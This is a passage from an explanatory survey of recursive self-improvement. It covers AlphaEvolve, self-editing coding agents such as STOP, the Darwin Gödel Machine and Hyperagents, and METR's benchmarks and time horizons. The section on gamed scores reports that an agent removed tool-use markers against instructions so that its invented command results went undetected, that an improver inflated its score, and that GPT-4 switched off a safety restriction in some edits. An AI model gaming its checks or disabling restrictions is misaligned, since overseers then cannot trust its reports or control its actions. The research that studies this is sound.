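That problem was to multiply two grids of numbers, called matrices, using as few multiplications as possible. Since 1969, the best general method for 4 × 4 matrices had used 49. AlphaEvolve searched for a program that would find a better method. It scored each program by the fewest multiplications the program reached and by how often it reached that number from different random starts. A program could therefore score higher by matching the old record more reliably, even without breaking it. The eventual program found a method that uses 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers.

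Getting there took 15 successive edits. If one proposal in ten had been right at each stage, making 15 correct edits one at a time would have taken about 150 trials, while making them all together would have taken $10^{15}$. (The real search was less tidy than this, of course.)

AlphaEvolve was also tested on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the gains were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way to arrange 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere, one more than the previous record. Novikov and colleagues suspect that many of the answers it only matched were already the best possible.

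### Data centres and Gemini's own training

Google's data centres have to decide which machine should run each incoming job. If a machine runs out of processing power while it still has plenty of memory, the memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve looked for a better formula for ranking the available machines, and a simulator scored each formula using records of past jobs. The formula it found is

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

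where $c$ is the fraction of a machine's free processing power that the job would use and $m$ is the fraction of its free memory. The machine with the highest score gets the job.

Suppose a job would use half the free processing power on each of two machines. On the first it would also use half the free memory, which gives a score of −3. On the second it would use only a tenth of the free memory, which gives −5.8. The job therefore goes to the first machine, where it uses the two resources evenly. The formula makes sense once you have it, but finding it required only a good simulator and reasonable guesses.

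Google tested the formula on recent jobs that the search hadn't used, then introduced it across its data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Mistakes would have done limited damage, because the formula only ranks machines that another program has already confirmed can run the job.

Gemini's training depends heavily on a routine for multiplying matrices. The routine divides large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the hardware and the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for rules for choosing the size, and scored them by measuring running time on Google's AI chips. The routine ran 23% faster on average with AlphaEvolve's rules than with rules written by experts, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve replaced months of engineers' work with days of automated experiments.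 Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it replaced weeks of work.

Making the routine 23% faster shortened training by only 1%, which implies that the routine took up about 5% of the training time. Even a routine that took no time at all would have shortened training by only about 5%. The search also couldn't change what the routine calculated, which kept the results correct but prevented it from finding a better way of training.

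Gemini had, in a sense, improved its own training. This isn't yet very recursive, since faster training doesn't by itself make the next Gemini better at suggesting edits. Google could use the saved computing time to train a slightly better model, but it would take about 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that each round of feedback takes months. They suggest training future models on what AlphaEvolve has achieved with current ones, which would more directly improve the model that suggests the edits.

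Another part of AlphaEvolve does change how it searches. The language model writes instructions for its own prompts, and the system evolves these instructions alongside the programs. Turning this off made the results on the matrix problem worse. The instructions are only a small part of the improver, though, and people still write the evaluator.

### AlphaEvolve's successors

By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The system also took two days to find better rules for which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. In Google's Spanner database, it reduced the extra data written to storage by 20%. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, a far bigger gain than the 1% for Gemini. Specialists had probably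 spent less time on Klarna's training code, leaving more room for improvement.

These examples come from Google, which sells the system, and they include only successes. Google doesn't say how many attempts failed or how many trials each success took. The examples therefore don't show that anyone could improve a typical program by a factor of two by running a search.

Other groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. With the same budget, it beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, two other open systems, on 6 of 9. CodeEvolve can use models whose weights anyone can download, so the approach doesn't depend on Google's models. But these are well-defined problems with automatic scoring, and several groups have worked on the same ones.

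### The price of a good evaluator

In all of these systems, the evaluator contains some of the understanding that the source of edits lacks. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user usually provides AlphaEvolve's evaluator, and that writing a good one can be hard. When researchers adapted AlphaEvolve to speed up encryption code, a programmer still had to provide the evaluator, expert instructions and a starting example (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints in their problems and adjusting the scoring to lead it to valid answers. They often didn't know exactly what they wanted until they saw the search produce something else.

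A good evaluator can also require a lot of computing. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on each candidate, which Novikov and colleagues say is feasible because it needs relatively few candidates. Testing 5,000 candidates for 100 hours each would take 500,000 hours of computing. A search guided by less understanding might need 5 million candidates, which would take 500 million hours. Searching with little understanding can therefore work well on machine code, where each test takes a tiny fraction of a second, but be impractical for problems where each test is slow.

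Much of AI research is slow to test. Suppose that testing a new training method on a reasonably large model takes a week, and a company can run ten tests at a time, or 520 a year. If an improvement needs three changes that help only in combination, about one in eight suggested changes has to be right for the company to expect to find the improvement within the year. Using smaller models would allow many more tests, but a method that helps a small model doesn't always help a large one.

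## Experiments with coding agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent's scaffold is ordinary code, so a language model can edit it, and people can test the new version fairly quickly by counting how many programming problems it solves. Since 2023, several groups have built agents that edit their own scaffolds while the model's weights stay fixed. These experiments are the most direct evidence on the starting threshold, because each changed program makes the next change.

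### STOP and its seed improver

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program that they called a seed improver. You give it a piece of code and a function that scores the code. It asks a language model for several better versions, scores them, and returns the best one. The improver is itself a piece of code, so you can also run it on itself:

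$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L).$$

Here $I_t$ is the improver after $t$ rounds, $L$ is the language model, and $\hat{u}$ scores an improver by the average quality of the improved programs it produces.

The practice problem was learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits and an answer, which depends on whether a hidden selection of those bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A few of the answers are wrong. The program has to predict the right answers for new strings, and guessing is right about half the time. With GPT-4 as the model, the seed improver produced programs that scored about 61%, and the average across five runs rose over the next three rounds.

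After four rounds, Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the better improvers on five new problems, and it beat the seed on all of them. On 3-SAT, a classic logic puzzle, the score rose from 21% to 75%, but on a problem about where to place facilities it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. GPT-4 most often proposed keeping a list of the best attempts and building on several of them. This resembles a search method that researchers published well after GPT-4's training data ended.

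The loop lowered the average score when it used weaker models. With GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, only 3 of 25 runs gained 3% or more. With Mixtral, a model with public weights, the score fell slowly because most of the edits were harmless, such as better documentation.

GPT-3.5 proposed reasonable ideas but often wrote code that was too simple or wrong. One of its strategies changed random text in a few lines of a program. Suppose such a strategy has a 2% chance of damaging each line. A five-line solution would escape damage about 90% of the time, but a 60-line improver would do so only about 30% of the time. A strategy can therefore seem to work on small programs but break the improver that uses it.

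For this loop, then, the starting threshold lay somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It didn't correspond to skill at the practice problem, since GPT-3.5 actually started with the higher score, 65% against 61%. (GPT-4 tended to write more ambitious programs, which ran out of time.)

### Newer models and a higher bar

Models that anyone can download now write much better code than the GPT-4 of 2023, so a threshold at that level now excludes few systems. Few later experiments vary the model that makes the edits, so there is little evidence on whether more elaborate self-editing has the same threshold.

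*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) cites an experiment by Xue and Yang, who let a model design its own improvement process while it was running and compared the results with those of two kinds of more structured process. The self-designed process gave better results than the structured ones with a strong model, but worse results with a medium one.

This means that the medium model would have done better with a ready-made procedure, not that it made itself worse, as GPT-3.5 did. A system can be good enough to improve itself but not good enough to decide how to do it, and deciding how seems to need a stronger model. One comparison can't establish how much stronger the model must be, or whether that would change with a different set of tasks.

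### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad round can spoil the rounds after it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, keep every working version instead. Their system replaces the proofs of the original Gödel machine with tests, and it starts with one deliberately simple coding agent. The agent consists of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands, and an editor that can only display or overwrite whole files. Each round goes like this:

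1. The system picks a parent from the archive, its collection of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It suggests one general improvement and writes it up like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks to show that it still works, and then up to 190 more if it does well.
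5. The child goes into the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and haven't yet had many children. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of tasks it solved and $n$ is the number of its working children. An agent that solved 50% of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solved only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent.

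Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. The score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. On Polyglot, o3-mini, another OpenAI model, attempted the tasks. Most of the changes were sensible but unremarkable. For example, the agents added an editor that could show part of a file and replace a single passage, and they began to attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt.

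These changes helped because the original scaffold kept the model from using much of its ability. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks in the original scaffold, no more than its predecessor had, but 59.5% in the improved one. Improving a crude scaffold is easier than making a model more capable, so the rise from 20% to 50% partly reflects how crude the original scaffold was.

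### How much of the gain came from self-improvement?

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers tested versions with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here are from a sample of 50 tasks, so they differ from the full-benchmark scores.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
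| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

In the version where the starting agent makes every edit, the agents improve but the improver doesn't, so the process isn't recursive. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. So most of the improvement came from ordinary search with a fixed improver, and letting the agents edit themselves added about 10 points on each benchmark.

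Even those 10 points are a little uncertain. The full run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the run with a fixed improver cost about $10,000, so some of the difference could be due to the extra spending. The later improvers also didn't get the same starting agents as the original one, so this isn't a swap test. The result does seem repeatable on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

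Removing the archive hurt performance more than removing the self-improvement. The version without an archive gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, although it used the same model and starting agent as the full system. Even in the full system, nearly half the new agents could no longer edit code. Both versions dropped these broken agents, but the one without an archive had to build on the latest working agent, however badly it performed.

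The starting threshold therefore depends on both the model's capability and how the loop handles failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was barely above the threshold without an archive but clearly above it with one. Researchers looked for ways to recover from bad edits long before language models. The survey by Ren and colleagues mentions Schmidhuber's "success-story algorithm" of the 1990s, which backtracked to undo earlier self-modifications so that long-term reward would keep accelerating.

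### The best agent may not be the best ancestor

The last row of the table is perhaps the most surprising. Always editing the best agent so far did about 10 points worse on SWE-bench than sometimes editing weaker ones. Two of the eventual winner's ancestors also scored lower than their own parents. An agent's score is evidently an imperfect guide to how good its descendants will be.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor from 2026, builds on this observation by judging each agent partly by its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks and its descendants average 40%, while agent B solves 42% and its descendants average 48%. Ranking the agents only by their own scores favours A, but estimating the potential of each whole line favours B, because the edits made in B's line tend to give better results.

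*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared the Huxley-Gödel Machine with the Darwin Gödel Machine on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 88.3% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 86.7%, a difference of about one task, which could easily be luck. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine took only a little more than a third as long. Judging agents by their descendants seems to have made the search faster without raising the level it reached.

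### Hyperagents: editing the improvement procedure

In both systems, people wrote part of the improver, and the agents couldn't change that part. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents carry out edits, but a fixed procedure decides what each edit should be. The design also relies on the benchmark testing programming. Self-editing is programming too, so an agent that improves on the benchmark will probably get better at editing its own code. If the benchmark tested poetry, an agent that improved on it might be no better at self-editing.

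*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by putting two agents into one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own instructions and code. Both start out simple. The task agent makes a single call to a language model, and the meta agent has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The meta agent can also see how earlier versions scored and how many rounds remain.

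On Polyglot, the new system gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, though its creators hadn't tailored it to coding. It also improved at reviewing research papers and at designing rewards for training robots, and those gains held on tasks that the search hadn't used. Versions without self-improvement made little or no progress. Removing self-improvement had a smaller effect on the Darwin Gödel Machine, as the table above shows, perhaps because the new system's simple meta agent left more room for improvement.

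Some of the most useful edits were to the improvement process itself. For example, the meta agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track which versions had done well. Zhang and colleagues then took programs that had developed on paper review and robotics and used them to produce agents for grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The programs did this well, and nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the transferred task agent.

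This is much stronger evidence of a better improver than a rising score would be, because it separates skill at improving from skill at the task. The improvement still took place within limits set by people, who froze the model, fixed the tests and, in the main experiments, also fixed the rule for choosing parents. The researchers accept that they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement. That would require evidence that successive rounds brought larger gains, not just that a later meta agent was better than the first.

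### Choosing changes without scores

So far, every system has needed a large number of test results. Ren and colleagues, whose co-authors include Schmidhuber, asked whether an agent could choose its own changes by reading code. Their system, ELITE, works like this:

1. The agent reads its own code and proposes several improvements, each of which addresses a specific weakness.
2. It makes each change separately, starting from the same version of itself.
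3. Simple automatic checks discard any version that doesn't run or lacks a required part.
4. The agent compares the remaining versions. It looks for changes that work well together, duplicate each other, conflict, are incomplete, or add needless complexity.
5. It writes a new version that combines the compatible changes. If this version passes stricter checks, it replaces the old one.

The new versions don't attempt any programming tasks during the process, so benchmark scores don't influence what the agent keeps. When the researchers tested the result afterwards, it scored 85.6% on the same 60 tasks, up from 60.0%. The two systems that used scores did only slightly better, and ELITE finished 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

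ELITE's model had to propose good edits and recognize them without seeing how they performed. The result counts against the idea that language models improve code only by making many guesses and using a test to choose among them. Picking good edits this way takes some understanding of software, or at least of what makes a coding agent work well. The model presumably got much of that understanding from training, since people have written a great deal about how to build coding agents. It might do far worse at choosing changes to something that few people have written about.

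ELITE still needed automatic checks that each version ran. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed them, so reading the code was not enough to catch every fatal mistake. The checks need far fewer resources than a benchmark, but they can't detect a change that runs without errors and makes the agent slightly worse, so ELITE is vulnerable to the slowly accumulating faults that worried Yampolskiy.

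### Partial transfer and gamed scores

A scaffold that improves on one benchmark may have become better at writing software in general or only at that benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results suggest some of both. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent developed on Polyglot showed a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

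Changing the model gives equally mixed results. The scaffold developed on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised o3-mini's score on that benchmark from 23% to 33%, and raised Claude 3.7's by much more. But the Polyglot scaffold, which had more than doubled o3-mini's score, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues take these last two gains as a sign that the improvements generalize across models, which seems too generous because gains of about one point could be noise.

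Answers could also leak into the scaffold, because when o1 suggested improvements on SWE-bench, it could see the official tests for the task the parent agent had failed. The researchers read through the changes and found no sign that an agent had memorized answers. The gain on Polyglot supports this finding, at least for the SWE-bench agent.

Outright gaming did occur in a side experiment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes invented the result of a command instead of running it, and the researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix this. The scaffold recorded special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it had invented a result. One agent got a perfect score after only two edits by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could then go on inventing results undetected. EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic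 gamed its score in a similar way.

The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that gaming was more common when the code was visible. STOP had a similar problem when one improver returned its answers in an unexpected format, which gave it an "accuracy" of over 1,000%. In a separate test of 10,000 edits, GPT-4 switched off a safety restriction in 0.42% of cases, often with a comment that this was more efficient. GPT-3.5 did so in 0.12%. Adding a warning did not clearly change either rate.

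These rates are low, but if one edit in 250 games the score, a run of 80 edits has about a 27% chance of including at least one such edit. A more capable model may also be better at finding tricks, so as a system improves, its evaluator needs to get better at catching them.

### Where the gains run out

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues offer a simple account of when a loop of self-revision has to slow down. Suppose the quality of an agent's work has a maximum of 1 and the agent starts at 0.6. All its later gains together can't exceed 0.4, so it can gain 0.05 per round for at most eight rounds. If it continues for longer, the gains have to shrink. In general, if $\eta_t$ is the gain in round $t$ and $V_0$ is the starting quality, then

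$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le 1 - V_0.$$

This follows almost from arithmetic alone, and it applies to any score with a maximum, including a benchmark percentage. If the set of changes an agent can make stays fixed, the gains will run out. The set can grow if the agent gives itself new tools. For example, an agent that writes and keeps a script for running tests in isolation can then check repairs it couldn't check before. The agent can then improve further, though a growing set of possible changes doesn't guarantee that the gains will last.

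Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume, without proving it, that a frozen model limits what any scaffold can achieve. The SWE-bench Pro comparison fits this assumption fairly well. Three quite different search methods scored within 3 points of one another (85.6%, 86.7% and 88.3%), as one would expect if the model, or a few very hard tasks, set the limit. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results also suggest that better weights raise the limit, because its improved scaffold scored 9.5 points higher with Claude 3.7 than with the model used to develop it.

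They also measured how fast the gains shrink when agents revise their own work, by giving two Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems. For the stronger model, Sonnet, the average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then to 0.029. For the weaker one, Haiku, it fell from 0.097 to 0.036 and then to 0.033. These averages exaggerate the decline somewhat, because solved problems add zero gain in every later round and the problems still unsolved are the hardest.

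These agents were revising repairs to other people's programs, not their own scaffolds, so the figures measure self-correction and are only indirect evidence about recursive self-improvement. The same is true of records from 401 sessions in which developers at one company worked with AI. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the changes got smaller as the session went on. On average, each change was about 77% as large as the one before.

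Shrinking changes within a session don't show that a programmer, human or AI, has reached a limit. The researchers also looked at 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, and their changes shrank too, to about 86% of the previous size each time. People generally make big changes first and polish afterwards, and these programmers came back later and wrote more software.

Running more copies of an agent doesn't obviously get around a ceiling either. The researchers pooled 30 workers, all Claude models with different settings, on the same 55 problems. A majority vote would have got 23 of the problems wrong, because more than half of the workers failed on each of them, and in every round there was at least one problem that no worker solved. This supports the suspicion that copies of one system tend to share its mistakes. Models from different companies might make more varied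 mistakes, but the researchers didn't test that.

A more decisive experiment would keep the model fixed and give it a series of better scaffolds, ending with one that the agent can extend with its own tools. The set of reachable changes has grown if new scaffolds let the agent solve problems that it couldn't solve before in any number of attempts, but not if they only let it solve the same problems sooner. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe this experiment but didn't run it.

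### Improving a scaffold and making a model

The argument for a high threshold assumed that improving a system takes at least as much skill as building it. For scaffolds, this is now clearly false, because a system can start to improve its scaffold while it is still well below the level of skilled engineers. Zhang and colleagues say that models hadn't yet matched the experts who build the best coding agents by hand, and their system's best agent still fell short of the leading commercial ones. But the agents improved their own code to about the level of the best publicly available, human-designed agent that others had checked.

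The results don't support the idea that a program needs almost no intelligence to improve its own code. GPT-3.5 could write working programs and had been trained on a great deal of material about software, yet its improver got worse as it rewrote it. Yudkowsky's imbecilic seed would have started with far less ability. The weakest model that succeeded in these experiments got its ability from training on an enormous amount of human writing, and people had paid for that training before the first round began.

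Zelikman and colleagues quote Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who wrote in 1966 that once self-improving programs crossed a certain threshold, "the world will not be the same". He expected a rapid evolutionary process to follow. Coding agents have crossed a threshold of this kind for their scaffolds, but the result was a few dozen rounds of improvements to their editing tools. The most likely reason is that these loops can make better use of the model's weights but can't change them.

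The experiments don't show that the agents could have made the model they run on. A programmer can write a better file editor in an afternoon, but making a model requires decisions about data, training methods and hardware. Zhang and colleagues expect that a future version could rewrite its own training code and produce a new model. They left this out of their experiments because training a model would have needed far more computing power and made the system much more complicated.

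## Tests of AI agents that train and speed up models

Researchers have started testing AI agents on most kinds of work involved in making a model, such as speeding up the training code, choosing the training data, running the training, and deciding which research question to pursue. Most of these tests use small models, because training a large one for every attempt would cost too much. The agent also usually works on a different model from the one it runs on. The results are therefore better evidence of whether agents have the skills that recursive self-improvement needs than of how long it would continue.

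### Short budgets and long ones

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, released RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks, such as making a piece of AI code run faster. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at the tasks for comparison. When agents and people both had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents wrote and tested code much faster, so they made the easy improvements early, but people made better use of extra time.

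METR has since made a similar comparison in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value up to that budget, after which the person is.

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a particular language model as fast as possible, to estimate how much human work a speedup takes. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, though it calls this figure very uncertain. Most of that time goes into ideas that don't work.

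Six AI models started from a record set in March 2026, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. METR estimates that a person could get a 1.5% speedup for about $3,750, so an agent that spent its whole $10,000 on that gain would cost more than twice as much. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

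The pattern from RE-Bench therefore still held in 2026, at least on code that people had already optimized heavily. The Decoder warns that the newest models could change this. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original.

### A 52-fold speedup

Anthropic gets far larger numbers from a test in which it gives its models the code for training a small AI model and asks them to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. According to Anthropic, a skilled person would need 4 to 8 hours to make it 4 times faster.

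Mythos Preview sped up training 52-fold, while an agent METR tested struggled to gain 1.5%. Mythos Preview is a stronger model, but the starting code probably matters more. Code that can run 52 times faster must have been very inefficient, whereas the speedrun's volunteers had already made theirs more than 20 times faster. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini's training is probably a better guide to what an agent could do for a company whose specialists have already optimized their code.

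Anthropic's human comparison also only covers speedups of up to 4 times. If every later doubling took a person as long as each of the first two, reaching 52 times would take 11 to 23 hours. It would probably take longer, because the easy improvements come first. People might also be unable to make some of the improvements, so we can't convert the result into hours of human work with any confidence.

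The change over time is more informative than the size of the speedup. The speedup rose from 3 times to 52 times in eleven months, which is a very large gain in skill at this kind of work. An agent needs to know a lot about software and hardware to do it, but it doesn't have to decide what counts as progress, because it can time the code and check that the training still works.

### Choosing the training data

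Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on selected examples to make it useful. Much of the skill in this stage, called post-training, lies in choosing the examples. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PARETORSI-GYM*, tested whether agents could choose examples that improved a model in mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science all at once. Each round went like this:

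1. The agent wrote down principles for choosing data, searched a public library of datasets, and picked up to 40,000 examples.
2. A fixed program trained the model on them. The agent could adjust only a few settings, such as how strongly each example changed the weights.
3. The agent saw the new model's scores and individual answers on a set of practice tests. It revised its principles and decided which version of the model to build on next.

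After five rounds, the researchers scored three small models, each with 3 to 7 billion weights, on tests that the agent had never seen. No people attempted the same task, so the only comparison is with the same models before the first round.

The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, raised the average score by 2.3 percentage points. OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol raised it by 0.6 points, and CheetahClaw, an open system running a DeepSeek model, lowered it by 0.3 points. These figures use the version of each model that did best on the practice tests. Scores for medicine and code tended to rise, while scores for mathematics fell. Even in its best round for mathematics, CheetahClaw lowered one model's score from 71% to 55%.

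The largest gain was in medicine, where Claude Code raised one model's score from 24% to 38%. That model had often failed to end its answers with the letter of an option, so some of the gain came from learning the answer format rather than medicine.

More rounds often didn't help. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, the version that did best on the practice tests came before the last round. An agent can keep earlier versions and return to one after a bad round, but it has to recognize when to go back or stop. The best version for medicine was rarely the best for mathematics, so even a perfect choice of round would usually have sacrificed some performance in at least one subject.

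The agents also seemed to choose data largely out of habit. Two runs of the same agent shared about 24% of the datasets they used between them, compared with 7% for runs of different agents. The overlap didn't rise when the two runs were improving the same model, so the agents apparently took little account of which model they were training. They also brought in fewer new datasets as a run went on.

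The scaffold made a surprising difference. Wang and colleagues had the same DeepSeek model improve the same small model in each of three scaffolds. The small model gained 4.3 points with Codex, 2.6 with Claude Code and 0.2 with CheetahClaw. Each scaffold was tested only once, so the order could be partly luck. If the effect is real, an agent that improved its own scaffold might also get better at training models, so improvements to the scaffold could eventually lead to better model weights.

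### Running all of post-training

Besides choosing data, a post-training team has to launch training runs, read the results and decide which changes to keep. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a system that did all of this without people for a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights. The system completed four rounds on clusters of AI chips over several weeks. Earlier public demonstrations of autonomous research on training had used models with about 124 million weights, roughly 240 times fewer.

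The paper claims only that this was the first publicly reported autonomous post-training run at such a scale, and explicitly avoids calling it the first to match human researchers. The same system also trained Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights. Human researchers have no public results to compare with those runs, so the runs establish that the system could complete the whole process, but not that the resulting models were as good as ones trained by human researchers.

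Keeping a training process running for weeks is an achievement, because one undetected fault can waste a lot of computing time. However, the system only improved models that people had already put through the initial training, which normally takes most of the computing power.

*RSI-Env* (2026) comes closer to recursion, because the agent trains the model it runs on. In one experiment, the agent initially scored 82.0% on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. It edited its scaffold and reached 85.0%. The edited agent then wrote 48 training examples, trained its own model on them, and reached 88.0%. Forty-eight examples can't contain many of the facts the benchmark tests, so the model probably learned a better way of answering rather than many new facts.

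This is a short chain, and we can't tell from the scores whether the edited agent was better at writing training examples than the original would have been. Gains on a target benchmark could also come with losses elsewhere. In *RSI-Env*, stronger outside agents didn't consistently produce better results when they did the improving, so general ability evidently isn't a very reliable guide to how good a system will be at making improvements.

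### Research questions without a score

All of these agents had a number to raise, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents without giving them one. Kirgis and colleagues chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave agents the central question of each. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have copied the answers from them. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

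The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results. The agents could evidently turn an idea into a working experiment, but they were much worse at designing experiments that would answer the question.

Two papers are very little evidence. Authors who have already spent a long time on a question may judge an approach unlike their own harshly, but they also know the subject well and can tell when an experiment fails to support its conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues chose this kind of grading because anonymous peer review is overstretched and its verdicts are partly random, so an AI-written paper that passes it may not be any good.

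Six days is also less time than most people spend on a research paper. A longer run might have gone better, but the results from RE-Bench and the data-selection test suggest that agents make poor use of extra time.

### The time horizon

Results as different as a faster training program and a failed research paper are hard to compare. METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the group's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is meant to put many tasks on one scale by how long they take people. An AI model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. It doesn't measure how long the AI works, which is usually much shorter.

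To calculate it, METR has agents attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, some of them from RE-Bench. It then fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 H - \log_2 t)}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $H$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = H$, the chance is one half. For example, if $H$ is 4 hours and $\beta$ is 0.5, the model has a 73% chance on a one-hour task and a 27% chance on a 16-hour one. It would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

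The time horizon averages over quite different tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates the horizon's doubling time at 196 days for models since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes in early 2025, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. People often extend this trend to predict when AI will be able to do research projects that last for months, so the measure has become important in arguments about RSI.

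### What an hour of human work means

The human times are one source of doubt. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, but they don't know the project as a regular employee would. METR says this probably makes the times too long, and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours. Nathan Witkin goes much further in *Against the METR graph*, objecting that the human sample is extremely small and biased and that the tasks are unrealistic. The tasks have automatic scoring, involve no other agents, and rarely penalize mistakes.

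Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So a steady doubling time doesn't mean that the models' underlying ability is improving at a steady rate.

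The measure also gets much less precise for the best models, because METR needs some tasks that a model can't do to find where its success rate falls to half, and these models can now do most of the long ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

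Even a precise time horizon might not apply to real work. Most projects that last months require collaboration, as METR (2026) points out, but none of METR's test tasks do. It isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean for a project in which a person would regularly talk to a manager.
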